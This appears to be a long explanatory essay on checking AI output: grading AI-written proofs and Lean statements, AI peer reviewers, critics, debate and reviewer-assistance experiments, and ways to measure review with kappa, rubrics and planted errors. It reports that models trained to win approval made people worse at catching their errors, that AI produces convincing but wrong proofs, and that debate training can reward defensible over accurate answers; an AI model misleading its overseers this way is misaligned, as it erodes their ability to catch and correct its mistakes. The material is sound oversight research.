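Referees seem to have agreed about most of the bad proofs. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) excludes one error-prone system and keeps only the proofs on which the referees agreed, which leaves 16 proofs, 13 flawed and 3 correct. The editors had failed 13 proofs from what appear to be the same three systems, so the referees probably disagreed mostly about whether good proofs needed small corrections.

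Thirty experts met for two days to grade the proofs, which comes to 60 working days, or about a day and a half per proof. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro had produced all ten of its proofs for $117. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, calls the grading "kind of a painful, thankless task" in Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*.

Grading only the conclusions takes less work but establishes less, because a faulty proof can reach the right conclusion. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) credits a later system, Ansatz, with nine full solutions to the same ten problems. Its grading sessions compared Ansatz's conclusions with the published answers and referees' summaries.

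By the third round, in October 2026, the best system solved nine of ten new problems, and GPT-6 Astra alone solved seven for $36, according to First Proof (2026). This round also introduced negative scores for wrong proofs to reflect the burden of reading them, while blank answers and openly partial ones scored zero for correctness (*From Solvers to Research*, 2026). If a wrong proof loses as many points as a right one gains, a system scores best by submitting only proofs that are more likely right than wrong.

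*From Solvers to Research* also warns against combining the second and third rounds into one success rate, because both the problems and the scoring changed. Still, if systems keep improving, referees will see fewer wrong proofs. Experiments in other fields suggest that people may miss a larger share of errors when errors are rarer.

### What a proof assistant checks

A proof assistant can do much of this checking instead. In Lean, a person or a model writes both the theorem and its proof in a programming language, and a small core program checks every inference. The result doesn't depend on how long the proof is or how confident its author sounds. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* explains that anyone can be confident in a proof that passes, as long as the formal statement of the problem is correct.

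A small slip can make the formal statement wrong. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. A formal version that omitted "positive" would be false, because 0³ + 1³ = 1³. That mistake is easy to spot in a one-line statement, but theorems in modern research often require pages of definitions, and a mistake in any definition could change what the theorem means.

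People who don't know Lean well will miss some differences. Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so 3 − 5 gives 0, and its standard library defines division by zero as zero. A formula copied from a textbook can therefore mean something else in Lean. A statement's assumptions can also contradict one another, in which case Lean will accept a valid proof of any conclusion, and the proof is no evidence that the conclusion is true.

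Epoch AI's own Lean benchmark depends on this kind of human check. It has 68 unsolved problems, and AI wrote the formal statements for 18 of them. These passed an initial review, but Epoch AI warns that its staff are not Lean experts and that errors may remain. Adamczewski and Bloom report in *FrontierMath Erdős* that GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of the problems with a budget of $300 per problem, and that four other AIs solved none. A convincing but wrong proof gets no credit. The low scores may partly reflect how hard it is to write proofs in Lean, as well as how hard the problems are.

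### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

In October 2026, OpenAI released far more AI mathematics than referees could quickly read. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems and published 722 manuscripts. Many of the proofs had been translated into Lean, and OpenAI said it would add more. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

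Refereeing 722 manuscripts at First Proof's rate of a day and a half per proof would take nearly 1,100 working days. Thirty specialists would need more than seven weeks, and they wouldn't have human solutions to compare with. Lean could do much of the line-by-line checking, but the specialists would still need to check the statements, look for missing credit to earlier work and decide which results matter.

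Choosing results from thousands of attempts also requires a very reliable check. Suppose a model solves 350 of 4,000 problems and writes a convincing but wrong proof for each of the others. A reviewer who approves every correct proof and catches 98% of the wrong ones would still approve 73 wrong proofs, about 17% of everything approved. A real model would probably report failure on many problems, so fewer wrong proofs would be approved. But Zvi's *New Math from OpenAI* quotes a prompt that told the model to resolve each problem and present a full solution even if the problem was open. That prompt gives a model less incentive to report failure than First Proof's negative scores do.

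Zvi also reports that three manuscripts were soon withdrawn, all from those without Lean proofs. We would expect this if formal checking works, but it is weak evidence. If half of the manuscripts lacked Lean proofs, three withdrawals chosen at random would all come from that half one time in eight. Mathematicians had also only just begun to read the 722 manuscripts, so the error rate may be higher than the 0.4% withdrawn so far.

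The blog post *Slopocalypse* says that some of the proofs are wrong and questions whether even the Lean-checked ones can be trusted. It is reasonable to question the formal statements, but there is much less reason to doubt the individual inferences.

### The cost of checking research papers

Experts can review AI research effectively when they have already studied the same question. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents questions from unpublished machine-learning research. The original researchers rejected the findings of both resulting papers, but they were unusually well prepared because they had done the research themselves. Two rejections also can't show how often these reviewers would wrongly reject sound findings.

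Most papers don't get reviewers like that, and AI is making papers easier to produce. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that 25% of mathematics preprints acknowledged using AI in August 2026, up from 4% in April, though some of the increase could come from authors becoming more willing to mention it. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation*, argues that the effort of writing a paper used to keep out a lot of unreliable work. Now that AI has removed much of that effort, checking all the papers could take more work than the scientific community can manage.

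Ma doubts that better AI will solve this on its own, because people who want to publish bad papers can keep using worse models. Ma focuses on validity, meaning whether the evidence and reasoning support a paper's claims. Reviewers can often get a first impression from the abstract of whether a paper is new or important, but to check validity they have to follow the whole argument. Ordinary prose makes this harder because authors leave assumptions unstated and scatter the evidence for a claim across several sections, so every careful reader has to reconstruct the argument.

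Ma proposes that authors also publish a "blueprint", a diagram that links each claim to its evidence, assumptions and definitions. Reviewers could check one link at a time and share the work. The idea comes from Lean projects, in which mathematicians break a long theorem into small pieces that different people can prove. Outside mathematics, no program can certify that an experiment supports a claim, so Ma aims only to make inspection easier.

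Writing a blueprint saves time overall only if enough people check the paper. If it takes the author ten hours and saves each careful reader two, five readers together save as much time as the author spent. With four reviewers and no other careful readers, the total time would go up, though the reviewers, whose time is scarcer, would still benefit.

AI could also produce convincing blueprints with little effort. A blueprint would have made it easier to see that the geometry proof in First Proof depended entirely on one quoted theorem. But a referee would still have had to open the cited paper to discover that the theorem didn't exist.

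## Experiments in which AI helps the reviewer

AI helped find faults in FrontierMath that expert reviewers had missed, which fits Leike's view that an AI assistant can make up for a reviewer's blind spots. But the benchmark audits didn't compare similar reviewers with and without AI, so they don't show how much AI improved the reviewers' judgement. Several experiments have made this comparison, and their results depend heavily on what the AI shows the reviewer.

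### AI critics

A critic is a model that looks for flaws in another model's output and describes them to a reviewer. In 2022, William Saunders and colleagues trained critics on summaries, and the critics pointed out important omissions as well as inaccuracies. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *FindTheFlaws*, report that reviewers who saw these criticisms found about 50% more flaws than without them. The value of that increase depends on how many flaws reviewers find unaided. A reviewer who finds 20% of the flaws alone would find 30% with this help and still miss most of them. Summaries also suit critics well, because a reviewer can check each criticism against the original text.

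In 2024, Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI introduced CriticGPT, which looks for bugs in code. They had contractors hide subtle bugs in programs that a model had written, then trained CriticGPT on those programs. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports that CriticGPT outperformed individual people, but that people working with CriticGPT did no better than CriticGPT alone. Finding as many bugs as possible therefore didn't require a person, though a person might still be useful for rejecting false reports, which a count of bugs doesn't measure.

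### Debate

Debate was designed to have two AI systems argue for opposite answers, in the hope that the false one would be harder to defend than to refute. For example, if one system says a bridge is safe because its beams can carry ten tonnes, the other only has to point to the line in the specification that gives their limit as five.

The main experiments with human judges used questions about stories from the QuALITY dataset. The debaters could quote from the story, but the judge couldn't read all of it. Julian Michael and colleagues found in 2023 that people judged more accurately after a debate than after "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for one answer. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues trained AI debaters only to be persuasive, without telling them which answers were correct, and the debates still helped people find the correct answers.

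Wen and colleagues used questions from the same source as Khan and found nearly the opposite. When they trained a single model to win approval, people became worse at catching its errors. The two experiments differ in many ways, but one likely reason the results differ is that a debater has an opponent who can expose a misleading quotation.

These results don't show that debate is better than asking a good model, because the consultant was right only half the time. Suppose people score 60% after consultancy and 75% after a debate. Someone who copied the answers of a model that was right 80% of the time would still score higher than both groups.

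The people in these experiments also didn't have the text, though they had the expertise to understand it. A quotation can supply a missing passage, but it can't quickly teach someone a field such as surgery. Jain and colleagues conclude from the earlier research that debate helps only when the debaters know something the judge doesn't. Even then, a short debate may not be enough. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that a single round of arguments didn't help people answer hard reading questions.

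Zachary Kenton and colleagues later tried debate on mathematics, code and logic puzzles, with AI models as the judges. Debate usually beat consultancy, especially when the debaters could choose which answer to defend. It is uncertain whether this would hold for human judges on equally technical questions. In the more recent experiment with GPT-3.5, people who read arguments for both answers were not significantly more accurate overall.

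Recchia and colleagues also give a reason to expect debate to fail on some hard questions. A model may recognise the right answer from patterns it can't put into words. For example, if the question is which word is most likely to come next in a technical document, the model might do better in a debate by defending a less likely word that it can give a tidy reason for. Training on such debates would reward answers that are easy to defend, even if they are less accurate.

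### How well AI finds errors alone

An assistant can only report errors that it has found, however it presents them. FindTheFlaws tests how well models find errors in worked answers to questions in medicine, science, mathematics, law, programming and Lojban. Some answers are correct, and others contain errors that specialists have described. Five models from 2024 and early 2025 had to classify each answer as correct or flawed and describe what was wrong with the flawed ones. The table shows some of the results.

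| | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Flawed answers for which it named the right error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One clinician, medical answers | 44% | 8% | 34% |
| o3-mini, medical answers | 78% | 0% | 66% |
| o3-mini, science answers | 96% | 45% | 62% |
| GPT-4o, science answers | 75% | 34% | 41% |

On the medical answers, o3-mini was clearly better than the clinician. But the reference answers for these questions are less certain than usual. They came from an American exam, most of the clinicians had trained in Britain, and each clinician agreed with the reference answer on only 51% to 59% of the questions. The researchers dropped 97 of the 319 questions because neither of the two clinicians who answered them had chosen the reference answer.

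A critic's high catch rate can be misleading. Among the science answers, o3-mini flagged nearly all the flawed ones, but also almost half of the correct ones. For about a third of the flawed answers, it gave the right verdict but didn't name the error that the specialists had identified. Some of these mismatches may only be disagreements about which step went wrong first. Still, a reviewer who checks the step a critic flagged and finds nothing wrong may dismiss a correct warning that the answer is flawed.

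Specialists still clearly outperformed models in Lojban, where an expert classified 92% of sentences correctly and the best model 84%. When an explanation reached the right verdict about a program through faulty reasoning, human experts identified the fault only 26% of the time and the best model 24%, so an AI assistant would be little help with this kind of error.

Litvak (2026) gave newer models a harder test in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planting 100 errors in ten psychology papers, some by changing the text and others by deleting important information. The best of 11 AI systems, a version of GPT-5.5, found 71 of the errors for about 30 cents a paper. The worst found 30, and all the systems together found 93.

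The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. For example, Litvak had deleted one paper's statements about preregistration (publishing a study's plan in advance) and about whether the researchers had reported everything they measured. Without these statements, a reader can't rule out that the researchers tried many analyses and published the one that worked. Human reviewers also seem to find omissions harder to spot than other errors, so AI may be least helpful with the errors that reviewers most need help finding.

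The pooled result also shows that the systems tended to miss the same errors. If each system had missed errors independently at its own rate, the chance of all 11 missing a particular error would have been about 1 in 6,500, and together they would almost certainly have found all 100. Adding more systems helps with errors that some systems can detect, but it can't be relied on to find an error that none of them checks for.

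Pooling also gives the reviewer a lot to read. The 11 systems made 3,641 comments, about 364 per paper, although many were probably duplicates and a few systems would find most of the errors. Litvak didn't measure false alarms. Most of the 512 comments from GPT-5.5's best run had nothing to do with the planted errors, and these could be anything from reports of serious flaws in the original papers to nonsense. Litvak used an AI model to match comments to planted errors and checked only some of its results.

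Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, measured false alarms as well as catch rates. They planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine-learning papers, then gave 12 AI systems both the altered and the original versions. The best system in astrophysics caught 71% of the planted errors, and a different system caught the most in machine learning, 81%. For most systems, less than 10% of the flags on the original papers were clearly wrong.

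Flags about mathematics were much less reliable. Across the systems that used leading models, 30% of these flags were clearly wrong in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. These figures also depend on automated judgements, here made by a component of Skepthical, a reviewing system that Zubeldia's team had built and was testing against the others.

AI is therefore useful for finding possible errors, but no human reviewer received its comments in these tests. Even a good list of errors helps only if the reviewer accepts the correct items and rejects the rest.

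### Showing evidence without a verdict

Bridgers, Jain and colleagues distinguish two ways of combining people with AI. In "rater assistance", the AI helps a person reach a verdict. In "hybridization", the person and the AI work separately, and a rule determines whose verdict is used. The goal of both is complementarity, where the combination does better than either alone. This is possible when people and the AI make different errors.

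At Google DeepMind, Jain and colleagues tried both on a realistic task, which was to decide whether sentences from Gemini's answers were factually accurate. They had reference answers for 1,918 sentences. Their AI fact-checker worked as follows:

1. It split the sentence into separate claims.
2. It searched the web for evidence about each claim and selected quotations.
3. It explained whether the evidence supported each claim and gave a verdict on the sentence.
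4. It repeated this process 50 times. The most common verdict became its answer, and the share of valid runs that agreed with it became its confidence.

The AI fact-checker was right about 87.7% of the sentences. The 475 people who checked them without help averaged 75.1%, and their majority verdicts were right 80.6% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the majority verdict. Using the majority verdict for those 280 sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers picked this cut-off because it worked well on these same sentences, so the gain might be slightly smaller on new ones.

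They then tested ten versions of the assistant, each with different reviewers. People relied too much on the versions that showed the AI's verdict, its confidence and its explanation. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) had warned that people who are "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI.

Another version showed only the search results and selected quotations, and left the verdict to the reviewer. This helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Overall accuracy reached 91.3% with this help. The AI alone gave wrong verdicts on about 236 sentences, compared with about 205 for the AI and unaided reviewers together, and about 167 for the AI and reviewers who saw the evidence.

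As reviewers became better at the task, even the evidence stopped helping, and the versions that pushed them towards a verdict made them less accurate. The reviewers came from Prolific and weren't selected for skill at fact-checking, so the evidence may at first have made up for research they didn't yet know how to do. An organisation that tested an assistant on new staff could therefore overestimate how much it would help them a few months later.

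### An average that hides a loss

The largest test of AI help for reviewers had less encouraging results. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items from eight datasets. Participants judged, for example, whether an AI's message was deceptive, whether a household robot should refuse a task, and which statements about a culture were true. The researchers chose tasks on which both people and models often made mistakes.

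Three people judged each item in each condition, and their most common answer counted as the reviewers' answer. Some worked unaided, and the others had one of two kinds of help:

- **Suggested answers.** Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave up to three possible answers, each with a short reason. The reviewer saw them in random order, without the model's confidence, and chose one or gave a different answer.
- **Subtasks.** Gemini 3 Flash split the task into smaller questions. It filled in the answers it was confident about, which the reviewer could edit, and left the others for the reviewer. It then combined everything into a final answer for the reviewer to check.

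Reviewers got 62.5% of the items right unaided, 61.7% with suggested answers, and 64.5% with subtasks. Judged by these totals alone, the help made little difference.

But reviewers are most useful when the model is wrong, so Shi and colleagues also measured how often reviewers answered those items correctly. This is stricter than a catch rate, because a reviewer can realise that the model is wrong and still give another wrong answer. On the items that Sonnet got wrong when it answered alone, reviewers' accuracy fell from 36.7% without help to 20.6% with suggested answers. On Gemini's errors, accuracy fell from 36.2% without help to 21.8% with subtasks.

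The table converts the published percentages into numbers of items per 1,000.

| | Right when the model was wrong | Right when the model was right | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided, compared with Sonnet | 127 | 498 | 625 |
| With Sonnet's suggested answers | 71 | 546 | 617 |
| Unaided, compared with Gemini | 132 | 493 | 625 |
| With Gemini's subtasks | 80 | 565 | 645 |

With suggested answers, reviewers got 48 more items right among those Sonnet had answered correctly, and 56 fewer among those it had answered incorrectly. Their total number of correct answers hardly changed, but they corrected 44% fewer of Sonnet's errors. With subtasks, their total rose even though they corrected about 40% fewer errors.

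If the model were more accurate, the loss would be even harder to see, and a company that judged the assistant by average accuracy would consider it a success. Suppose Sonnet had been right 95% of the time instead of 65%, and reviewers had responded to its right and wrong answers as they did in the experiment. Suggested answers would then have raised the reviewers' average accuracy from about 74% to 80%, but reviewers would still have corrected 44% fewer errors.

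Reviewers with AI help were also worse at refusing unsafe robot tasks. When a robot had received detailed instructions for something unsafe, unaided reviewers correctly refused 89.7% of the time, compared with 81.2% for reviewers given suggested answers and 84.9% for those given subtasks. However, reviewers with help approved more of the safe tasks.

### Why the help failed

Offering several answers was meant to stop reviewers from simply accepting the one the model rated most likely, but it didn't work well. On the deception task, when Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another of its suggestions was right, only 11% of the reviewers who chose a suggestion chose the right one. Choosing a suggestion at random would have done much better. Reviewers couldn't see which answer was the top one, so presumably Sonnet wrote a more convincing reason for it.

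The subtasks were supposed to leave the uncertain parts to the reviewer. But on the questions about culture, Gemini filled in 96% of the subtasks and left nothing blank in most sessions, so reviewers were mostly checking answers it had already given.

One item shows how both kinds of help could mislead reviewers. A user had asked whether studies had found that music could have bad effects on hormones, and reviewers had to choose between two replies. Both made the same four points, but one ended by asking whether these resembled what the user had seen in a movie. The user had preferred that reply, and all three unaided reviewers chose it. Sonnet objected that the movie was out of place. Gemini split the problem into subtasks, one of which established that the user's message didn't mention a movie. All six reviewers who saw this help chose the other reply.

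The objection would be right if the conversation had started with that message, but there was an earlier part that neither the reviewers nor the models could see, and the movie may well have come up there. The subtask was easy to verify and its answer was correct, but that answer made a doubtful conclusion look more certain.

Both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 percentage points on questions, based on legislation and medical sources, about when it is appropriate to treat groups of people differently. On factual questions, suggested answers lowered accuracy by 26.3 points. The assistants couldn't search the web, although the models could when they answered these questions alone, so an assistant with web search might have avoided some of that loss.

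These comparisons are observational. The researchers recruited people for each condition in separate studies and can't show that assignment was random. Some groups were also small, with only 11 unaided reviewers for the household tasks. Still, reviewers with help did better than unaided reviewers when the model was right and worse when it was wrong, as we would expect if they were following the model. If the groups had differed in ability, we would expect the better group to do better in both cases. The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction.

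### Choosing between the person and the model

Reviewers and models made different mistakes, so there was a lot to gain from combining them. Unaided reviewers were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of the items, a share that Shi and colleagues call the "opportunity". Sonnet was right on 65.3%, so someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have been right on 78.0%.

They also measured how closely the errors were related, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The figure was 0.41 for a model and the reviewers but 0.60 for Sonnet and Gemini. Unaided reviewers corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets, although they were less accurate than Gemini overall. A second model is therefore a poorer substitute for a person than its accuracy suggests. But the reviewers' errors were still far from independent of the models' errors.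 The reviewers and Sonnet were both wrong on 22% of the items, compared with about 13% if their errors had been unrelated.

To benefit from the reviewers' answers, a rule has to pick out the items on which the person is right and the model is wrong, while avoiding those on which the model is right and the person is wrong, which made up 15.5% of the items. A rule that used the reviewers' answers for a random half of the items would gain about 6.4 points and lose about 7.8, so it would do worse than Sonnet alone.

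Better rules for combining the reviewer's and the model's answers gained very little. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of datasets, models, kinds of help and confidence measures. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the results, the rules averaged 0.3 points below using whichever of the person or model was more accurate. Across all test items, the best rule for combining Sonnet with unaided reviewers scored 68.0%, compared with 67.0% for Sonnet alone and 79.1% for a perfect choice between the two.

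The main difficulty was that models were often confident when wrong. On the unsafe household tasks, one rule chose between Sonnet's answer and the reviewers' by comparing how consistently each had answered, with ties going to Sonnet. It rejected 39 correct answers from the reviewers because Sonnet had given the same wrong answer all five times. In the Google DeepMind experiment, by contrast, the AI's confidence was a fairly good guide to its accuracy, which made it possible to find a group of sentences on which people did better than the AI.

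If choosing between them gains so little, a company might decide to drop the reviewer wherever the AI is more accurate. Bridgers and colleagues reply that some questions are about what people value, and only people can provide that information. A commenter on their post objected that if an AI could predict what a committee of people would decide, the committee wouldn't need to meet. Bridgers and colleagues answered that someone would still have to check the AI's predictions.

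### Evidence or one more thing to trust

An AI assistant adds evidence when it gives reviewers something they can check, such as an input that makes a program fail or the page of a source that contradicts a claim. If it gives them only a verdict, a confidence score or a completed form, they have to decide whether to trust the assistant as well as the original output. They may be no better at judging the assistant than the output, especially if the assistant is similar to the model that produced the output and misses similar errors.

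In Zubeldia and colleagues' test, for example, Skepthical had to retrieve and read each cited paper, and it found 47% of the planted citation errors in astrophysics, while no other system found more than 27%. Claude Code could also have downloaded the papers but never did. Skepthical had no such lead in machine learning, probably because the other models were already more familiar with that literature. A reviewer who receives the relevant passage can compare it with the claim, rather than trust a "looks correct" verdict that depends on what the model can recall of the paper.

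Evidence can still mislead reviewers if the assistant chooses it badly, as selective quotations did in Wen and colleagues' experiment. Reviewers therefore need to be able to open the full source and to know whether the assistant also looked for evidence against the claim.

An assistant's report of no problems is stronger evidence against some kinds of error than others. Suppose a paper has a 30% chance of containing a serious error. If an AI system that finds 71% of such errors and never raises a false alarm reports no problems, the chance falls to about 11%. But if the possible error is an omission of the kind that all of Litvak's systems missed, the same report leaves the chance at 30%.

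Checking evidence takes time, and reviewers short of time may go back to trusting the assistant. Shi and colleagues found that spending much longer on items didn't consistently make people more accurate, so extra time helps only if people spend it on something informative. They find showing evidence without a verdict promising, but recommend testing it on wrong answers the model gave with high confidence. A rule that sends people only the cases where the model is uncertain would never show them those errors.

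## How review can be made objective and measured

With help from AI, reviewers can keep the same average accuracy but correct far fewer of the model's errors. An organisation therefore needs to measure whether its review works. People often ask for "objective" review, which can mean that reviewers agree with each other or with the facts.

### Agreement with each other and with the facts

If five pharmacists all rely on the same outdated dosing guideline, they will agree about every prescription and approve the same wrong ones. Agreement between them is easy to measure, because it requires no reference answers, but it is also easy to overrate. Suppose two reviewers, A and B, each check the same 100 outputs:

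| | B approves | B rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A approves | 90 | 4 | 94 |
| A rejects | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Total | 94 | 6 | 100 |

They agree on 92% of the outputs. But each of them approves 94%, so they would often agree even if they gave their verdicts at random. The agreement to expect by chance is 0.94 × 0.94 + 0.06 × 0.06, or about 88.7%. Cohen's kappa, a measure from 1960, corrects for this:

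kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Here it is (0.92 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887), or about 0.29. If both reviewers approved all 100 outputs, which they could do without reading any of them, observed and expected agreement would both be 100% and the formula would divide zero by zero. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out that kappa is undefined in this case rather than perfect.

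Neither 92% nor 0.29 shows who is right, because the table would be the same whichever outputs were wrong. If the only wrong outputs are the six that A rejected, A has made no mistakes and B has caught two of the six errors. If 20 outputs are wrong and 14 of them are among the 90 that both approved, the two reviewers together have caught only six.

Physicians' verdicts show a similar gap between raw agreement and kappa. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), physicians judged whether answers from five AI models were correct. They agreed on 80.1% to 89.1% of the answers, depending on the model, but the average kappa was only 0.555 to 0.656. The gap was widest for two models that were right less than a fifth of the time, since reviewers who reject most answers often agree by chance.

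*MedEvoEval* (2026) allows a comparison between the two kinds of objectivity. Two physicians separately judged the diagnoses in 80 AI outputs, and software scored the same outputs against an answer key. The physicians agreed with each other on 91.25% of the outputs. One agreed with the software on 86.25%, and the other on 90%. Because the verdicts were yes-or-no, one physician must have matched the software whenever the two disagreed. The percentages therefore imply that the physicians agreed with each other but not with the software on six outputs. Comparing the physicians' verdicts would not have flagged those six. The software may have been wrong about them, but that could be settled only by examining the cases.

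### Fixing the criteria

A review procedure should start with a written definition of an error. *One note in three* (2026) examined notes from three AI scribes and found that the share of notes flagged could be 28% or 97%, depending only on the review standard. Two hospitals using the same scribe could therefore report very different error rates and both be correct. The paper also mentions a vendor's score of 90.2%, for which missing information counted as a defect only if it was major or critical.

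Written criteria, or rubrics, can also make verdicts more consistent. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) had AI models grade how serious omissions from clinical notes were. Without a rubric, two models from the same family gave the same grade in 66% of 171 cases, a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of only 0.177. With a rubric, two models from different families reached a kappa of 0.662. Because the pairs were different, the rubric may not account for the whole gap. But we would expect related models to agree more than unrelated ones, so the rubric probably improved agreement.

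The rubric also made both graders more severe, so it changed which grade they agreed on as well as how often they agreed. A badly written rubric could make reviewers consistently wrong. To check for this, a clinician graded 12 errors from a companion study. The clinician's grade matched the rubric-based grade on nine errors and differed by one grade on the other three, which is reassuring, although 12 is a very small sample.

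Narrow yes-or-no criteria seem to work better than a single overall score. *RubricsTree* (2026) split the evaluation of AI health advice into such criteria and compared its automatic scores with those of six clinical experts. Agreement between the automatic and expert scores, measured by kappa, was 0.787, compared with 0.431 for an existing method that scored each answer as a whole. This shows that software can apply narrow criteria much as experts do, but not how well the experts agreed with one another. An answer could also meet every criterion and still mislead the patient overall.

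Some judgements stay inconsistent. The German physicians agreed far less about how difficult each question was than about whether the answer was correct. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, if experts can't apply a rubric consistently, a model that copies one expert's decisions may learn only that person's habits.

### Establishing the reference answer first

Whoever sets the reference answer should do so before seeing the AI's output, because people tend to stay close to an answer they have already seen. The reference scores in the study of teaching videos had this weakness.

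*Known Good, Known Bad* (Lavinda, 2026) describes a procedure for testing evaluators in chemistry. An instructor first works out the right evaluation of a laboratory result from facts that anyone can check, such as the balanced equation, the units and the published melting point. The instructor then makes a second version with exactly one fact changed. If the wording or length changed too, nobody could be sure why an evaluator judged the two versions differently. The unaltered version tests for false alarms, and the altered one tests whether the evaluator notices the error.

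Lavinda tried this on ChatGPT, which flagged three of five altered facts when asked for a routine evaluation. In another case, it flagged a mistake in the units only after a second prompt, then kept a conclusion that depended on the mistake. Finding an error and correcting it therefore need separate scores. The trial had only six conversations, and Lavinda scored them knowing which facts were wrong. The same procedure should work for people, though each reviewer could see only one version of a case.

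When no calculation or source can give the answer, researchers often use a majority vote. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), three senior physicians judged whether AI answers met each criterion in a rubric, without seeing one another's verdicts, and the majority verdict became the reference. This is reasonable, but the reference is still a form of agreement, and it can make the people who voted look more accurate than they are. If three people decided by tossing coins, each would match the majority 75% of the time, because the majority includes their own vote. A fairer test compares each reviewer only with the others.

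### Hiding the source and dividing the output

Reviewers should not know who or what produced an output unless they need to. A label naming the source may on its own have only a small effect, as it did for the Greek teachers, but a claim about the source's track record could matter more, because reviewers can use it to decide how much care to take.

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) tested how a stated error rate affects an AI reviewer's checking. The reviewer checked short financial briefs with nine figures each, and could look up the correct figures one line at a time. A wrong figure appeared in 30% of the briefs. When Lijo told the reviewer this, it let no wrong figures through. When Lijo told it that the rate was only 3%, it looked up far fewer figures, and 9 of the 40 briefs still had a wrong figure afterwards. Telling the reviewer to treat the 3% as unverified reduced this only to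 7. In most of the reviews with that instruction, the reviewer wrote that the 3% was unverified and then checked nothing.

People may respond to warnings better than this model did. Still, the result suggests that removing a misleading claim is safer than warning reviewers about it. Hiding the source also hides useful information, because reviewers who know that a language model wrote a legal memo know to look for invented cases. An organisation can compensate by listing the known kinds of mistakes in the review criteria.

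The next step is to divide the output into claims that can each be true or false. The sentence "She stopped taking ibuprofen in March because of stomach pain" contains three claims, about a drug, a date and a reason. A doctor who remembers the stomach pain may accept the whole sentence, even if the patient stopped in May. Lavinda's students similarly judge separately whether a cited paper exists and whether it supports the claim attached to it.

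To catch omissions, the reviewer also needs a list of what the output should contain, drawn from the recording, the source document or a professional standard. Litvak planted one of the errors by deleting a sentence that explained how a psychology paper had calculated its main measure. A reviewer with a list requiring papers to explain their measures would notice the gap.

### Recording the evidence for each verdict

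For each claim, the reviewer should record the passage, test result or calculation that supports the verdict. Lavinda's scoring, for example, requires a quotation and a separate scientific reason. A colleague can then recheck a disputed verdict in a minute or two without repeating the whole review.

These records can show why errors got through. Lijo's software logged every figure the AI reviewer looked up. In the comparisons with the false 3% claim, the reviewer corrected the wrong figure all 20 times it looked at a line that exposed it. All 16 misses occurred when it had not looked at such a line. Teaching this reviewer to recognise wrong figures would therefore have been useless. Records of people's work are less conclusive, since someone can open a document without reading it, but they could at least identify reviewers who never opened the source.

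### Planting errors

The most direct way to measure a catch rate during ordinary work is to plant known errors. Many airports do this with threat image projection, in which software adds an X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag. The screener presses a button if something looks suspicious, and the software then shows whether the threat was planted. If it was, the screener examines the bag's image again with the threat removed.

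The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015), as it stood in January 2020, requires these systems to give no hint that a planted image is coming, to tell screeners when they have missed one, and to keep each person's results for at least a year.

In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) studied about 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years, to find out how many images it takes to measure a person's performance. Reliability is the share of the variation in people's scores that reflects real differences between them rather than luck. About 100 planted images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, provided the images were hard enough that screeners missed more than a tenth of them.

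That is enough for a first impression, but Buser and colleagues cite a recommended minimum of 0.8, and ideally 0.9, when a score has consequences for the person. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts how reliability grows with the length of a test:

*r*₂ = *k* *r*₁ / (1 + (*k* − 1) *r*₁)

Here *r*₁ is the original reliability and *r*₂ is the reliability of a test *k* times as long. If a test with 100 images has a reliability of 0.7, reaching 0.8 would take about 170 images and reaching 0.9 about 390.

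Screeners' scores on planted images also predicted who would catch real prohibited items. Buser and colleagues compared the scores with the results of nearly 1,200 tests in which the airport had sent people through security carrying such items. This link wasn't obvious beforehand, because screeners in an earlier study had considered about a third of planted images unrealistic, and previous research on whether the scores predicted anything had been inconclusive.

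An organisation could do the same with AI output, but collecting enough results would take time. Threats appeared in 2.9% of the bags at this airport. If planted errors appeared at a similar rate, in 3% of AI-drafted notes, a doctor reviewing 20 notes a day would need about 167 working days to collect 100 results. Ten doctors in a department could collect 100 between them in less than a month, enough to estimate the department's catch rate to within about 10 percentage points. The software would also have to restore the correct text every time, because a planted wrong dose left in a patient's record could do serious harm.

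Planting errors also makes errors less rare, which may keep reviewers from giving up the search too soon. It also lets reviewers find out what they missed, feedback that students needed before they learned to distrust a consistently wrong assistant.

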